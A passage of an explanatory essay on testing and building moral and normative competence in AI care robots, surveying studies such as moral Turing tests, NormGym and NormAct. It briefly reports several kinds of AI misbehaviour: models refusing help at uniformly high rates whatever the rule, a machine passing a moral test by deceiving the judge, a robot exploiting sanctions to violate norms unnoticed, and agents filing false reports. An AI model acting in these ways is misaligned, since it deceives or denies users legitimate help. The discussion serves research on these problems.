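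The proposed moratorium is harder to apply now than it was in 2018. A language model installed to plan meals will also weigh a user's refusal of help against the chance that she has broken her hip, if that situation arises, even if the seller never mentioned ethics. A regulator could still forbid a robot running the model to act on the model's judgment, and require it to follow a rule for falls that the user agreed to while she was well. The robot would then call for help even if she said she had only lain down to look for an earring.

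## Telling moral competence from right answers

One robot calls for help whenever it finds its user on the floor, while another first works out whether she is hurt. Both will be right whenever she is hurt, so someone who tested them only on falls that injure her would give them the same mark. The difference would appear when she was on the floor for another reason, such as looking for a dropped earring, and the first robot called for help she didn't need.

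### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral Turing test limits the conversation to moral questions. A machine passes if the judge can't tell its answers from the person's. Much of the test's appeal is that the judge doesn't need a theory of ethics.

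Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that a moral Turing test is a poor way to evaluate machines, even when it compares actions instead of conversation. Because the test rewards imitation, a machine can pass by deceiving the judge. A robot that says it would feel terrible about lying to an old woman sounds more human than one that admits it feels nothing. The test can also miss bad reasoning, since the judge never sees how the machine reached its answer. It also holds machines to a human standard even where they could do better. People forget promises and favour their friends, so a robot that never did either might give itself away. Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, which means showing from a system's design that it will meet a stated requirement.

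An experiment with a language model supports their last point. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports that people rated a model's moral evaluations as better than human ones, particularly when the wrong directly harmed someone and didn't just breach a convention. But people could also tell which evaluations came from the machine, so the model failed the test. A buyer choosing a source of moral advice would care about the quality of the evaluations and hardly at all about whether people could tell that a machine wrote them.

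### Performance and competence

In February 2026 *Nature* published a plan by Julia Haas and ten colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, for testing whether AI systems have moral competence or only imitate it. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the plan distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This definition of competence is narrower than Malle and Scheutz's list of capacities, which also includes talking to others about norms, but correct answers alone cannot show that a system meets it.

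Haas and her colleagues see three obstacles to testing for moral competence. One is that a language model may be imitating. Its training data includes most of the moral test questions that people have devised, along with commentary on them, so it can repeat a good answer without working it out. They propose writing new questions to catch a model that produces the answer an examiner seems to want. One of theirs involves artificial insemination within a family, which makes it confusing who is whose father and half-brother. The case is useful because it looks a little like incest, which the training data covers at length, but involves no sex between relatives.

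The second obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once, and their importance depends on context. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the secret is a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The researchers therefore want test questions in which an examiner can change both morally relevant and irrelevant details. They also want each question asked in several wordings and formats.

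The third is that moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, which better questions cannot solve. Haas and her colleagues suggest that writing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global initiative. The philosopher Seth Lazar's research group uses a looser standard. As Lazar explains in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the group counts an answer as reasonable if it is well argued and within the socially acceptable range. That avoids naming a single right answer, but the range may include cruel norms if the society has them. A separate test is needed to find out whether a machine can learn a norm that is new to it.

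### Changing one detail

Suppose the ALMI robot's user is on the kitchen floor on a Monday. She says that she slipped and that nothing hurts, and she tells the robot not to call her daughter. The robot stays with her, asks her to move her legs, and does not make the call.

Suppose only the day changes, from Monday to Tuesday. If the robot now rings the daughter, something other than the user's situation determined its choice, and Monday's good answer was partly luck. If it still doesn't ring her, we learn less, because a robot that never rang anyone would do the same.

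The examiner can then return to Monday's case and change only one thing she says. She now tells the robot that her mother will be along in a minute to help her up, but her mother died thirty years ago, so she may be too confused to make a decision about refusing help. If the robot still doesn't ring or do anything else to get her help, it is probably reacting only to the words of her refusal. If it does ring, it has given the right answer, but possibly for a bad reason, since any mention of a dead parent might have made it ring. To check, the examiner can run another version in which she remarks that her late mother once slipped on the same tiles. In that version, the robot should again not ring.

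A machine that always gives the same answer can pass one moral test and fail another. Lazar describes much the same fault in real models. His group asked models to help people get around rules. Some of the rules were absurd, unjust or illegitimate, while in other cases refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule, and xAI's Grok was about equally willing to help in every case. Claude and Gemini models distinguished better between the cases. If the test had included only cases where refusal was justified, the GPT models would have scored very well.

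### Answers that move, and answers that should

The smallest irrelevant change is to the form of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone has to decide whom it will hit. They found that models' choices could depend on how the prompt was worded and how the two options were labelled. If a model spares the pedestrians under one pair of labels and the passengers under another, its choices aren't based on a moral judgement about pedestrians. Haas and her colleagues cite a similar finding that models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

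Many researchers deal with variation in a model's answers by averaging them. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put each dilemma to a model in three formats, with the options in both orders, ten times each, for a total of 60 answers. This is a sensible way to measure the model's overall tendency. But a care robot may decide only once, in whichever format its engineers picked, so its user gets a single answer rather than the average.

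Irrelevant content can also change a model's answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short narratives and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and placed them before unrelated moral questions. For example, a story about a foul smell might precede a choice between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them. In clear cases like this one, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the right action, by an average of 30 percentage points. In a separate test of judgements about other people, they made Gemma 3 4B 48 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong. Apart from GPT-4.1, the models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the best models, but they matter more for a cheap household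 robot that has to work offline.

Sauter and Schirmer tried the opposite, changing details that might well matter. They started from 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader if that is the only way to save hostages. Then they spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the decision-maker's own family. They define a model's shift as

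shift = P(breaks the rule, changed case) − P(breaks the rule, original case).

Nearly all of the 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas moved in the same direction. But people shifted most when family was at stake, by 12 points, whereas most models shifted most when the consequences were spelled out.

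Agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o Mini matched the human majority in 65% of the original cases, and OpenHermes 2.5, an older open model, matched it in 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts were closer to the human ones than GPT-4o Mini's were for two of the three kinds of change. Twenty dilemmas are weak evidence about any one model, but we would expect this pattern if giving right answers and being sensitive to reasons are different things.

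The study also shows that sorting details into relevant and irrelevant takes moral judgement. A hostage's terrified screams don't change how many people will die, so a strict utilitarian might treat a response to them as an error, much as Shaw and colleagues treat a response to a bad smell. Someone else might say that the screams make clear what is at stake. An examiner who wants an uncontroversial test has to use only details like the day of the week, which are the least likely to affect a model's answer.

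### Finding the facts that matter

Most tests of this kind give the machine a short description written by someone who already knew the moral question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models published since 2020 and found only one in which a model had to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. All but one scored the model's verdicts. Just under half asked for a justification, and three tested whether the model could recognize that it needed more information.

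Kilov and colleagues, whose five-part test of moral judgement was discussed earlier, ran two experiments to see how much the tidy descriptions help. In the first, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 stories from earlier research, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five parts, and GPT-4o did better on four.

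The second experiment used the new stories with hidden facts, which the researchers had also stripped of morally loaded language. This time 586 people judged, and three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of relevant features to a human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. It is hard to say what caused the drop, because the second set of stories was both noisier and new to the models, while the first set may have been in their training data. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public.

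The models did somewhat better at recognising missing information. Four of the six beat the public at this in the first experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the second. However, the researchers asked outright what else would be useful to know. Nobody will ask a care robot that question, so it has to recognise unprompted that it doesn't know whether the user hit her head.

Much of the same group has since become more optimistic. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 cases and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of each case, both in its plain form and with added noise. The noise was either irrelevant detail, an unrelated chat history or one of the emotional stories that Shaw and colleagues used. Software then scored how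 similar the two lists were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A very small model, included as a check on the method, scored about as low as the unrelated cases in several conditions.

The researchers say that this measures stability rather than correctness. A model that gave the same bland list for every case would look perfectly stable. Comparing unrelated cases helps detect this, because that model's lists for them would also be alike. Scoring higher than unrelated cases do is also a weak test. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, and the researchers can't rule out that models sometimes left out a morally important one.

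The results don't really contradict those of Shaw and colleagues, because the newer models are much larger and the two studies measured different outputs. A model that has just read about a foul smell could list the same considerations as before and still weigh them differently when it has to choose.

A dispute over another benchmark involves a similar gap between listing relevant considerations and using them. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote marking schemes for moral dilemmas, and the best models' analyses earned only about 60% to 75% of the marks. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that this was unfair because the philosophers had tried to list everything relevant, while the models had answered an open question. When they asked models to write marking schemes too, the schemes from three leading models captured 84% to 89%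 of the content of the philosophers' schemes. They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were worded ambiguously or too narrowly, and rewriting them raised the models' original scores by 18 points on average.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too harsh, but their own measure may be too generous. Mistral 7B, a weak model from 2023, earned only 54% for its own analyses but captured 86% of the philosophers' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If a model that weak does so well, listing everything that could matter in a dilemma is either easy to do or easy to score well on. Such a list is not enough for a carer, who needs to know which two or three things matter now.

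### Right action, wrong reason

Robots see their surroundings rather than read descriptions of them. *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, NoRA, made from 1,420 clips of everyday life, each about five seconds long and filmed by people wearing cameras. A model has to propose reasonable next actions for the person wearing the camera, name the visible facts that support each action, and explain how those facts support it. People annotated 190 of the clips in the same way, and GPT-5.4 annotated the rest.

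The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1: how well the model's actions match the annotated ones (*A*), how well its facts do (*F*), and whether it attached the right facts and reasons to the right actions (*S*). The overall score for a clip is

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3).

Because the parts are multiplied, a model can't fully make up for bad reasons with good actions. For example, a model with 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.1 for support gets 0.43, compared with 0.63 under a simple average.

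None of the 12 models tested did well on this scale, and the highest score, from GPT-5.2, was 0.385. Most models were best at the facts and worst at the actions, which they had to propose themselves rather than choose from a list. In one clip, the person wearing the camera has picked up a badminton shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B proposed serving it over the net and gave reasons that would apply to any rally. This was scored as close to the right action, even though the player had her hand out for the shuttlecock.

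A model can propose reasonable actions and still score low on NoRA, because the annotators couldn't list every reasonable thing to do. Three people who each suggested an action for 30 of the clips matched the annotations at only 0.26 on average, lower than most of the models on the corresponding measure, though the conditions differed. The researchers therefore use the scores to compare models and don't treat them as percentages of competence.

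The overall score can also stay surprisingly high even when the reasons are wrong. When the researchers replaced the reasons in the human annotations with wrong ones and left the actions and facts unchanged, the result still scored 0.83. Finding a model that does the right thing for the wrong reason therefore requires looking at the support score separately. Even then, the reasons are those the model generates when prompted, which may not be what produced the action.

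### Is reliable performance enough?

A user might reasonably say that if the robot treats her well every day, she doesn't need to know why. We seldom examine a human carer's reasons for being gentle. A robot's reasons are harder to discover, but anyone can count how often it does something wrong.

Haas and her colleagues reply that demonstrated competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A good record covers only the situations that have come up. Kilov and colleagues illustrate this with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, but would look competent until someone asked it to divide by a half. Similarly, a robot that has learned to respect refusals from lucid users has a perfect record until its user becomes confused.

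Lazar thinks coherence is the property that carries over to new cases. An agent is coherent if its judgements in different cases make sense together. His group tested models for coherence with 100 ladders of seven statements, each statement clearly better than the last. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between a statement from a ladder and an unrelated one. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They seemed less coherent on subjects further from their training, where users would most need to rely on them.

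How much the reply matters depends on the machine's job. Within a few months, a machine that only announces mealtimes will have encountered nearly every situation it ever will, so its record is then enough to judge it by. A robot that lives with someone whose memory is failing will keep encountering new situations, so its record is not enough.

The reply is weakened by the fact that nearly all of these experiments test what a model says about a case. Models that recognise household dangers or know the copyright rule still often fail to act on that knowledge. Lazar concedes that studying whether models understand reasons may not help them act well, as hoped. He remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. If understanding doesn't carry over into action, a test of competence may predict no more than the plain record does.

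An experiment could settle this, though none of these studies has run one. Researchers would score a dozen or more models with equally good records on ordinary care tasks, testing each on changed details, hidden facts and stated reasons. They would then have each model control a simulated robot in situations unlike those in the earlier tests, and people who didn't know the scores would judge what the robot did. If models with higher competence scores made fewer mistakes, buyers and regulators would have good grounds to ask for such scores. If the scores didn't predict mistakes, the user would be right to rely on a model's record and to be careful whenever something new happened at home.

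## Learning the norms of a particular place

To behave well for years, a care robot has to learn norms after it arrives in a home, and someone has to decide which ones it may learn. If its user's sister moves in, for example, she may take the chair by the window, want the washing machine off by nine, and dislike a machine calling her by her first name. The developers could not have known this when they trained the robot, so even a robot with a faultless record could still be rude to her.

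### Why developers cannot install good conduct once

A group has far more norms than its members could list. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) observes that groups class almost every behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, so the freedom to choose one's own books is a norm, just as a ban on blasphemous books is.

Most norms are also local. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) asked people what one should do in everyday places such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the norms people named, 95% applied to only one of the places. This research was preliminary, and asking about a particular place prompts people to name norms specific to it, but the result suggests that a robot could carry over few norms from one setting to another.

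Norms can shift within a single conversation, and people seldom state them. A few appear on signs, but most adults would struggle to write down the rules of their own kitchen. Some norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are also arbitrary. They make nobody healthier or richer, yet people enforce them vigorously. Researchers call these "silly rules", though Wynn and colleagues consider them essential to keeping a group's norms stable. A robot cannot work out such rules from kindness, common sense or the law, so it has to find out what they are.

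A developer can still install many norms as written rules, such as those against theft and cruelty, which hold nearly everywhere. It is harder to install the other norms that make a robot tolerable in a particular home.

### What having a norm requires

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in coffee is only a common preference, because many people do it without demanding it of each other.

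On this account, an agent *has* a norm if it knows that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other. It *complies* with the norm if it also tries to follow the instruction for those reasons. A robot that stays out of the bathroom only because it cannot open the door does not comply with any norm, even though nobody could fault its behaviour, and nothing would keep it out if someone fitted an automatic door.

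Demands also vary in strength, from what people frown upon to what they forbid. Malle and colleagues suggest a scale that runs from 0 for a prohibited action, through 0.5 for an optional one, to 1 for a required one. They write a norm as

D(action, context) = a value between 0 and 1,

with a margin of uncertainty that reflects how widely people follow it. For the ALMI robot, interrupting a phone call might have a value of 0.2, and warning the user about a burning pan a value of 1. If the pan catches fire during a call, the robot has to break one of the two norms, and it should break the one with the weaker demand, which is the one closer to 0.5.

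A robot can estimate such values from the instructions people occasionally give, and it can learn a lot from what others do, for instance whether they clear their own dishes in a cafeteria. But prohibitions are hard to learn by observation, because when everyone respects one there is usually nothing to see. Common behavior can also reflect desires rather than norms. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing is a norm. One clue is that people wait even though they would rather be served at once. Another is that others tell off anyone who pushes in.

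Disapproval is the clearest evidence of a prohibition, but Malle and colleagues warn against relying on it. People rarely praise ordinary good behaviour, and there is little to disapprove of in a community that follows its norms well. A robot raised in a well-run home would therefore get few corrections to learn from, even though the home would otherwise be a good place to raise it.

### Normative competence

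Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, uses the term "normative competence" for an ability that centres on social sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which she co-authored, summarises it as an agent's ability to detect these sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that produced them, and adjust both what it does and what it sanctions in others.

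Suppose the user waves the ALMI robot away while she is on the phone. The robot has to recognise the wave as a sanction rather than a greeting. It then has to attribute the wave to the interruption, rather than to the side it approached from or the lunch it was announcing, and wait the next time she is on the phone. Attribution is probably the hardest step because people rarely explain their sanctions and often just go quiet or leave the room.

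Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm, since a community might follow a norm so consistently that nobody ever has to enforce it. This matters in practice because a robot that learned only from sanctions would have to break such a norm to discover it.

Normative competence also doesn't guarantee good will. A robot that predicts sanctions well can use that skill to respect people's norms, or to work out when nobody will notice a violation. A robot that did the latter would be the social equivalent of the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, which obeys the law only when the consequences of getting caught would be too severe.

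### NormGym

A new member of staff in a care home has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Li and colleagues start from this example, but their test uses arbitrary norms so that a model cannot succeed from knowledge of what people usually do.

The test takes place on a grid laid out as one of ten public places, such as a café. A language model controls a newcomer, which has to reach a place such as the counter or a seat and then leave. Five to nine other agents, run by simple scripts, go about their own business. One hidden norm, from a set of 50, applies to everybody. Some norms limit where agents may go, such as leaving only by the left door, and others limit how they move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Others require agents to queue in a zigzag or share out seats by shirt colour.

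Agents are physically able to violate the norm. When one does, it loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal, and a red X that all the others can see appears on it for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm. At each step, the model chooses a move and revises a written hypothesis about the norm. The café always includes an agent that doesn't know the norm, so there are violations to observe.

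The model then uses its final statement, which it can no longer revise, in three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that an agent taking the shortest route would always break the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
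|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show that once it had the norm, it could nearly always follow it, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. Claude Opus 5 reached almost all its goals, so its failures were mostly norm violations. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to new places.

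The human figure in the table is based on only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each one. Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, not to measure average performance, which would presumably have been lower. The models' scores may also be out of date, since developers have released stronger models than these three.

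The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their statements of the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others commit one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised the rule only after it was penalised itself. Human participants, by contrast, said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

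The set-up may have contributed to this. The models had a full record of only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps that involved a sanction, so they no longer had access to most of the compliant behaviour they had seen. An engineer could give a robot a longer memory. Li and colleagues further trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching.

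A robot can learn from its own mistakes in a simulated café because they do little harm there. In a care home, a robot that learned this way would find out that a resident's diagnosis is private only after disclosing it to other people.

### Copying habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues tested mostly smaller models. A newcomer, run by the small model Gemma 3 4B, discusses hard multiple-choice questions with two other models that follow a hidden norm, such as putting a star in every message, opening with the invented word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The others sanction the newcomer by withholding their reasoning whenever its latest message breaks the norm. When the message complies, they share their reasoning, and the newcomer gets more answers right.

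The newcomer hardly ever followed the norm when it had only a memory of earlier discussions, even when Claude Sonnet took the role. It was not told there was a norm to look for, which makes the test harder than NormGym but closer to real life. It did better when a second model inferred the norm and edited its messages. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, the messages complied 69% of the time. Some of the remaining failures had little to do with social understanding, because language models find it hard to use a word an exact number of times even when asked directly. Across all the editors, compliance averaged 17% when the norm required such a count and 61% when it was to insert a symbol or phrase.

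The more revealing experiment gave the other models personal habits that nobody enforced, such as writing everything in lower case or overusing exclamation marks. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the editing model's description of it also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

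Wynn and colleagues then limited each message to 200 words and gave the other models long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for the answer. With nearly every editor, both norm-following and correct answers fell steeply, and with Gemma 4 31B they fell by more than half. A newcomer that could tell norms from habits would have avoided this by skipping the sonnet. Young children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but they copy less when doing so has a downside for them.

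Li and colleagues ran a similar check with a much better result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it inferred rules about queuing and right of way from the pauses and missed the rule about which door to use.

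Differences in design probably explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than most of the models Wynn and colleagues used, and the check included only norms it had already learned perfectly. A red X also shows who broke the norm and when, whereas silence could have many causes. In their scoring, Wynn and colleagues counted the copying itself, while a NormGym agent that pauses after every move still succeeds if it arrives in time and breaks no norm.

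On that last point, the two studies may agree more than their headline results suggest. Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final statements into separate rules and found that 43% were spurious, meaning the norm neither stated nor implied them. In one episode, the model correctly worked out how to queue but also decided it had to leave by a certain route and avoid certain areas. Such extra rules do little harm in a café, but a care robot that believed it must never enter the hall while a visitor was there might not reach one who had collapsed.

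### Norms that nobody mentions

A robot does not have to learn every norm from scratch, because language models already encode common ones, such as knocking before entering and waiting in a queue. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such norms when nobody mentions them.

Researchers built 550 simulated scenes set in homes and streets. In each, a model gets a robot's view of the scene and an ordinary goal, then plans a sequence of actions. It can always reach the goal in either an acceptable or an unacceptable way. For example, it can cross the road at the crossing or wherever it is, and it can fetch an object with or without asking the owner.

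GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials overall but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. A general hint, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The models stayed out of private rooms in only 0.7% of trials when unprompted, compared with 71.3% when told the rule.

The researchers also tried three other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Giving it five general norms from a large database barely improved its compliance, from 21.6% to 24.5%. Hints from a small model they had trained to find the relevant norm in an image raised compliance to 50.2%. Describing the relevant objects and people in the scene, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67.1%, almost the level reached when the model was given the rule. The model had evidently learned the norms well enough but failed to detect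 what in the scene made them relevant. The agents that used copyrighted pictures without opening the copyright notice had much the same problem.

The lowest scores are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. No model washed a used dish or returned a shared object without a hint. Some people would expect a helper to do both, while others would be annoyed by a robot that did things they hadn't asked for. Zhao and colleagues accept that their norms are not culturally universal, and a robot that plans from a single scene cannot learn what the particular household expects.

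As the hints stated the rule more explicitly, the models overlooked the norm less often, but a growing share of trials failed because the models gave up the goal to follow the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal. For example, a robot might stay out of the bedroom as its user wants but fail to deliver the medicine.

### Prejudice and bad teachers

Suppose the residents of a care home look down on a Romani woman who lives there, and people at the other tables frown and mutter whenever the robot brings her tea first. If the robot detects the frowns, correctly attributes them to the serving order, and serves her last from then on, it meets Hadfield's definition of normative competence but wrongs the woman.

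The residents enforce this norm, but none of them could justify it to her. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* likewise separates a group's norms from morality, which "may be critical of the norms of a particular society".

NormGym shows that normative competence depends little on a norm's content. Seven of its 50 norms sort agents by group, for instance by assigning each shirt colour its own door. The groups mean nothing in the simulation, but an agent can get full marks only by learning to segregate itself. Forbidding robots to learn any norm that mentions groups would be too crude, because it would also rule out the norms for staff entrances and women's changing rooms.

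A robot also receives most of its sanctions from the people best able to give them. A confident son and a busy nurse correct it all day, while a resident with advanced dementia may object in ways it does not recognise. People outside the room cannot correct it at all. If the robot weighs sanctions by how often they occur, it will gradually come to serve the people who correct it most.

Someone may also sanction a robot deliberately to change its behavior. Instead of ordering the robot to lie, the son who finds his mother's friend tiresome can scold it each time it puts the friend's call through, and it will learn to stop.

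In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that could report rivals for breaking the rules. Any report removed the rival from the competition. Half the agents had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the task. On a simulated social network and in a contest between chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports, and reporting removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. In a simulated fishery, the badly trained agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing hurt them too.

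Ye and Steinhardt found that it helped to keep a record of each agent's reliability and to penalise repeated misbehaviour more heavily. Their best mechanism was as successful as the simple one against dishonest agents and removed half as many honest ones. A care robot could similarly give less weight to someone whose corrections others keep contradicting. But the simulated agents had written rules, so a report could be checked against them. With unwritten norms, agreement among people is often the only standard available. In the dining room, a reliability record based on agreement would count against the one resident who objected to the way the others treated the Romani woman.

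### What should stay fixed and what may adapt

Malle and colleagues propose that a robot start with legal, moral and social norms suited to its job, then update them through instruction, observation and approval or disapproval, and ask for advice when it needs to. They acknowledge that some people will be bad teachers, as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016. They reply that children have bad teachers too, and that we must trust communities to make up for them. This is a fair answer to the problem of a few malicious users, but it does not help when the community itself is prejudiced.

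Those who favour adaptation have a better reply: fixed norms can be prejudiced too. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as "gypsy" before any robot running it had met a care-home resident. A robot whose norms were permanently fixed in 1950 might have insisted on discussing a woman's health with her husband. Communities sometimes improve their norms, and a robot that cannot adapt will keep following the old ones. Somebody also has to choose the fixed principles, and a manufacturer on another continent is poorly placed to decide how people should live in a Spanish care home.

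Some protections are worth having only if local approval cannot remove them. A resident most needs protection from discrimination when everyone around her approves of the discrimination. The same is true of theft, deception and the exposure of private information, and communities disagree least about these matters. There is therefore a strong argument for giving a robot principles that local correction cannot change when the harm is serious and the victim is unlikely to be among the people correcting it. The argument is weak for norms such as table manners.

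Learning a norm is also different from obeying it. The robot in the dining room should learn that people frown when it serves the Romani woman, because it may need to report this to the manager or keep her away from a table where others will insult her. But it should always serve her as well as it serves anyone else. Enforcing a norm is a further step. Hadfield's definition includes adjusting what one sanctions in others, but a robot can follow a household's norms without telling guests to do the same. Until researchers know how people respond to criticism from robots, there is little reason to let a robot enforce silly rules.

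For a care robot, the division might look like this:

| Matter | Stays fixed | May adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Health information stays private unless the user agrees to share it | Which doors need a knock, and who may hear about ordinary plans |
| Equal treatment | Everyone gets equally good care | Forms of address, seating, and the order of serving when nobody loses by it |
| Reminders | The robot never pretends that someone has taken a medicine | Timing, tone and number of repetitions |
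| Correction | The user can always object, and someone independent reviews what the robot has learned | The words and gestures that count as an objection |

Even the simplest principle in the fixed column takes some normative competence to apply. One person takes being called by their first name as a sign of equal respect, while the user's sister takes it as an insult, so a robot has to address them differently to treat them equally well. A robot that learns this much while in use may also drift, which is a further reason to keep evaluating it.

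A care home resident may ask that only women help her in the bathroom, and many homes would respect that. She may also ask that no foreign carers help her. The two requests look very similar to a robot because both sort carers by group, both concern her own body, and ignoring either would upset her. A robot that learned only from sanctions would grant both, while one with a fixed ban on sorting people would refuse both. Neither response is right, so until robots can reliably tell such cases apart, a person should decide, preferably one who does not depend on the resident's good opinion.

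## Written rules and learned values

To give a care robot principles that the people around it cannot train away, developers must either write them as rules or let the robot infer them from how people behave. In the mid-2010s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others proposed inferring them through inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a score, whereas the inverse version starts from observed behaviour and infers the goals or rewards that would explain it. A robot that had repeatedly watched carers knock on bedroom doors might infer that knocking is valued, without anyone having to write a rule about it.

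Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) that this technique alone cannot make a machine ethical, because an observer of behaviour misses too much of what makes an act right or wrong.

### What observed behaviour leaves out

Carers can follow the same norm in different ways. When a resident cries out in pain, one carer may call a nurse while another hurries over to hold her hand. Both are attending to someone in pain, but a robot that compares only their movements would see the two examples as contradictory. The same act can also follow from different norms. A carer may shut a bedroom door to give the resident privacy or to keep out a draught. A robot that concludes the draught is the reason will leave the door open in summer, even when the resident needs privacy.

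The people a robot watches may also behave badly. Arnold and colleagues imagine a simulated shopper with $50 in a shop that sells a trinket for $30. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses the equivalent of $100. Buying gains the shopper $30, while stealing gains $60 − $100*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of getting caught. Stealing therefore gains more whenever *p* is below 30%, and a machine that inferred its values from such shoppers would learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues accept that any technique for learning morals by watching people has this problem.

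Arnold and colleagues' argument about time is specific to reward functions. In its usual form, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose a robot carries trays back and forth between a kitchen and a bedroom, passing through a hall each way. Which way it should turn in the hall depends on which room it came from. But any reward of this form has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so a robot with that policy always turns the same way in the hall. If it always turns towards the bedroom, it makes one correct trip and never gets back to the kitchen. If it turns at random, it goes wrong half the time. Arnold and colleagues prove the point for an abstract case with the same structure.

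An engineer could split the hall into two states, one for each direction of travel. Arnold and colleagues agree that this would work, but somebody has to decide which parts of the past matter morally, and inverse reinforcement learning does not do that. Recording the whole past would not solve the problem, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not reuse what it had learned.

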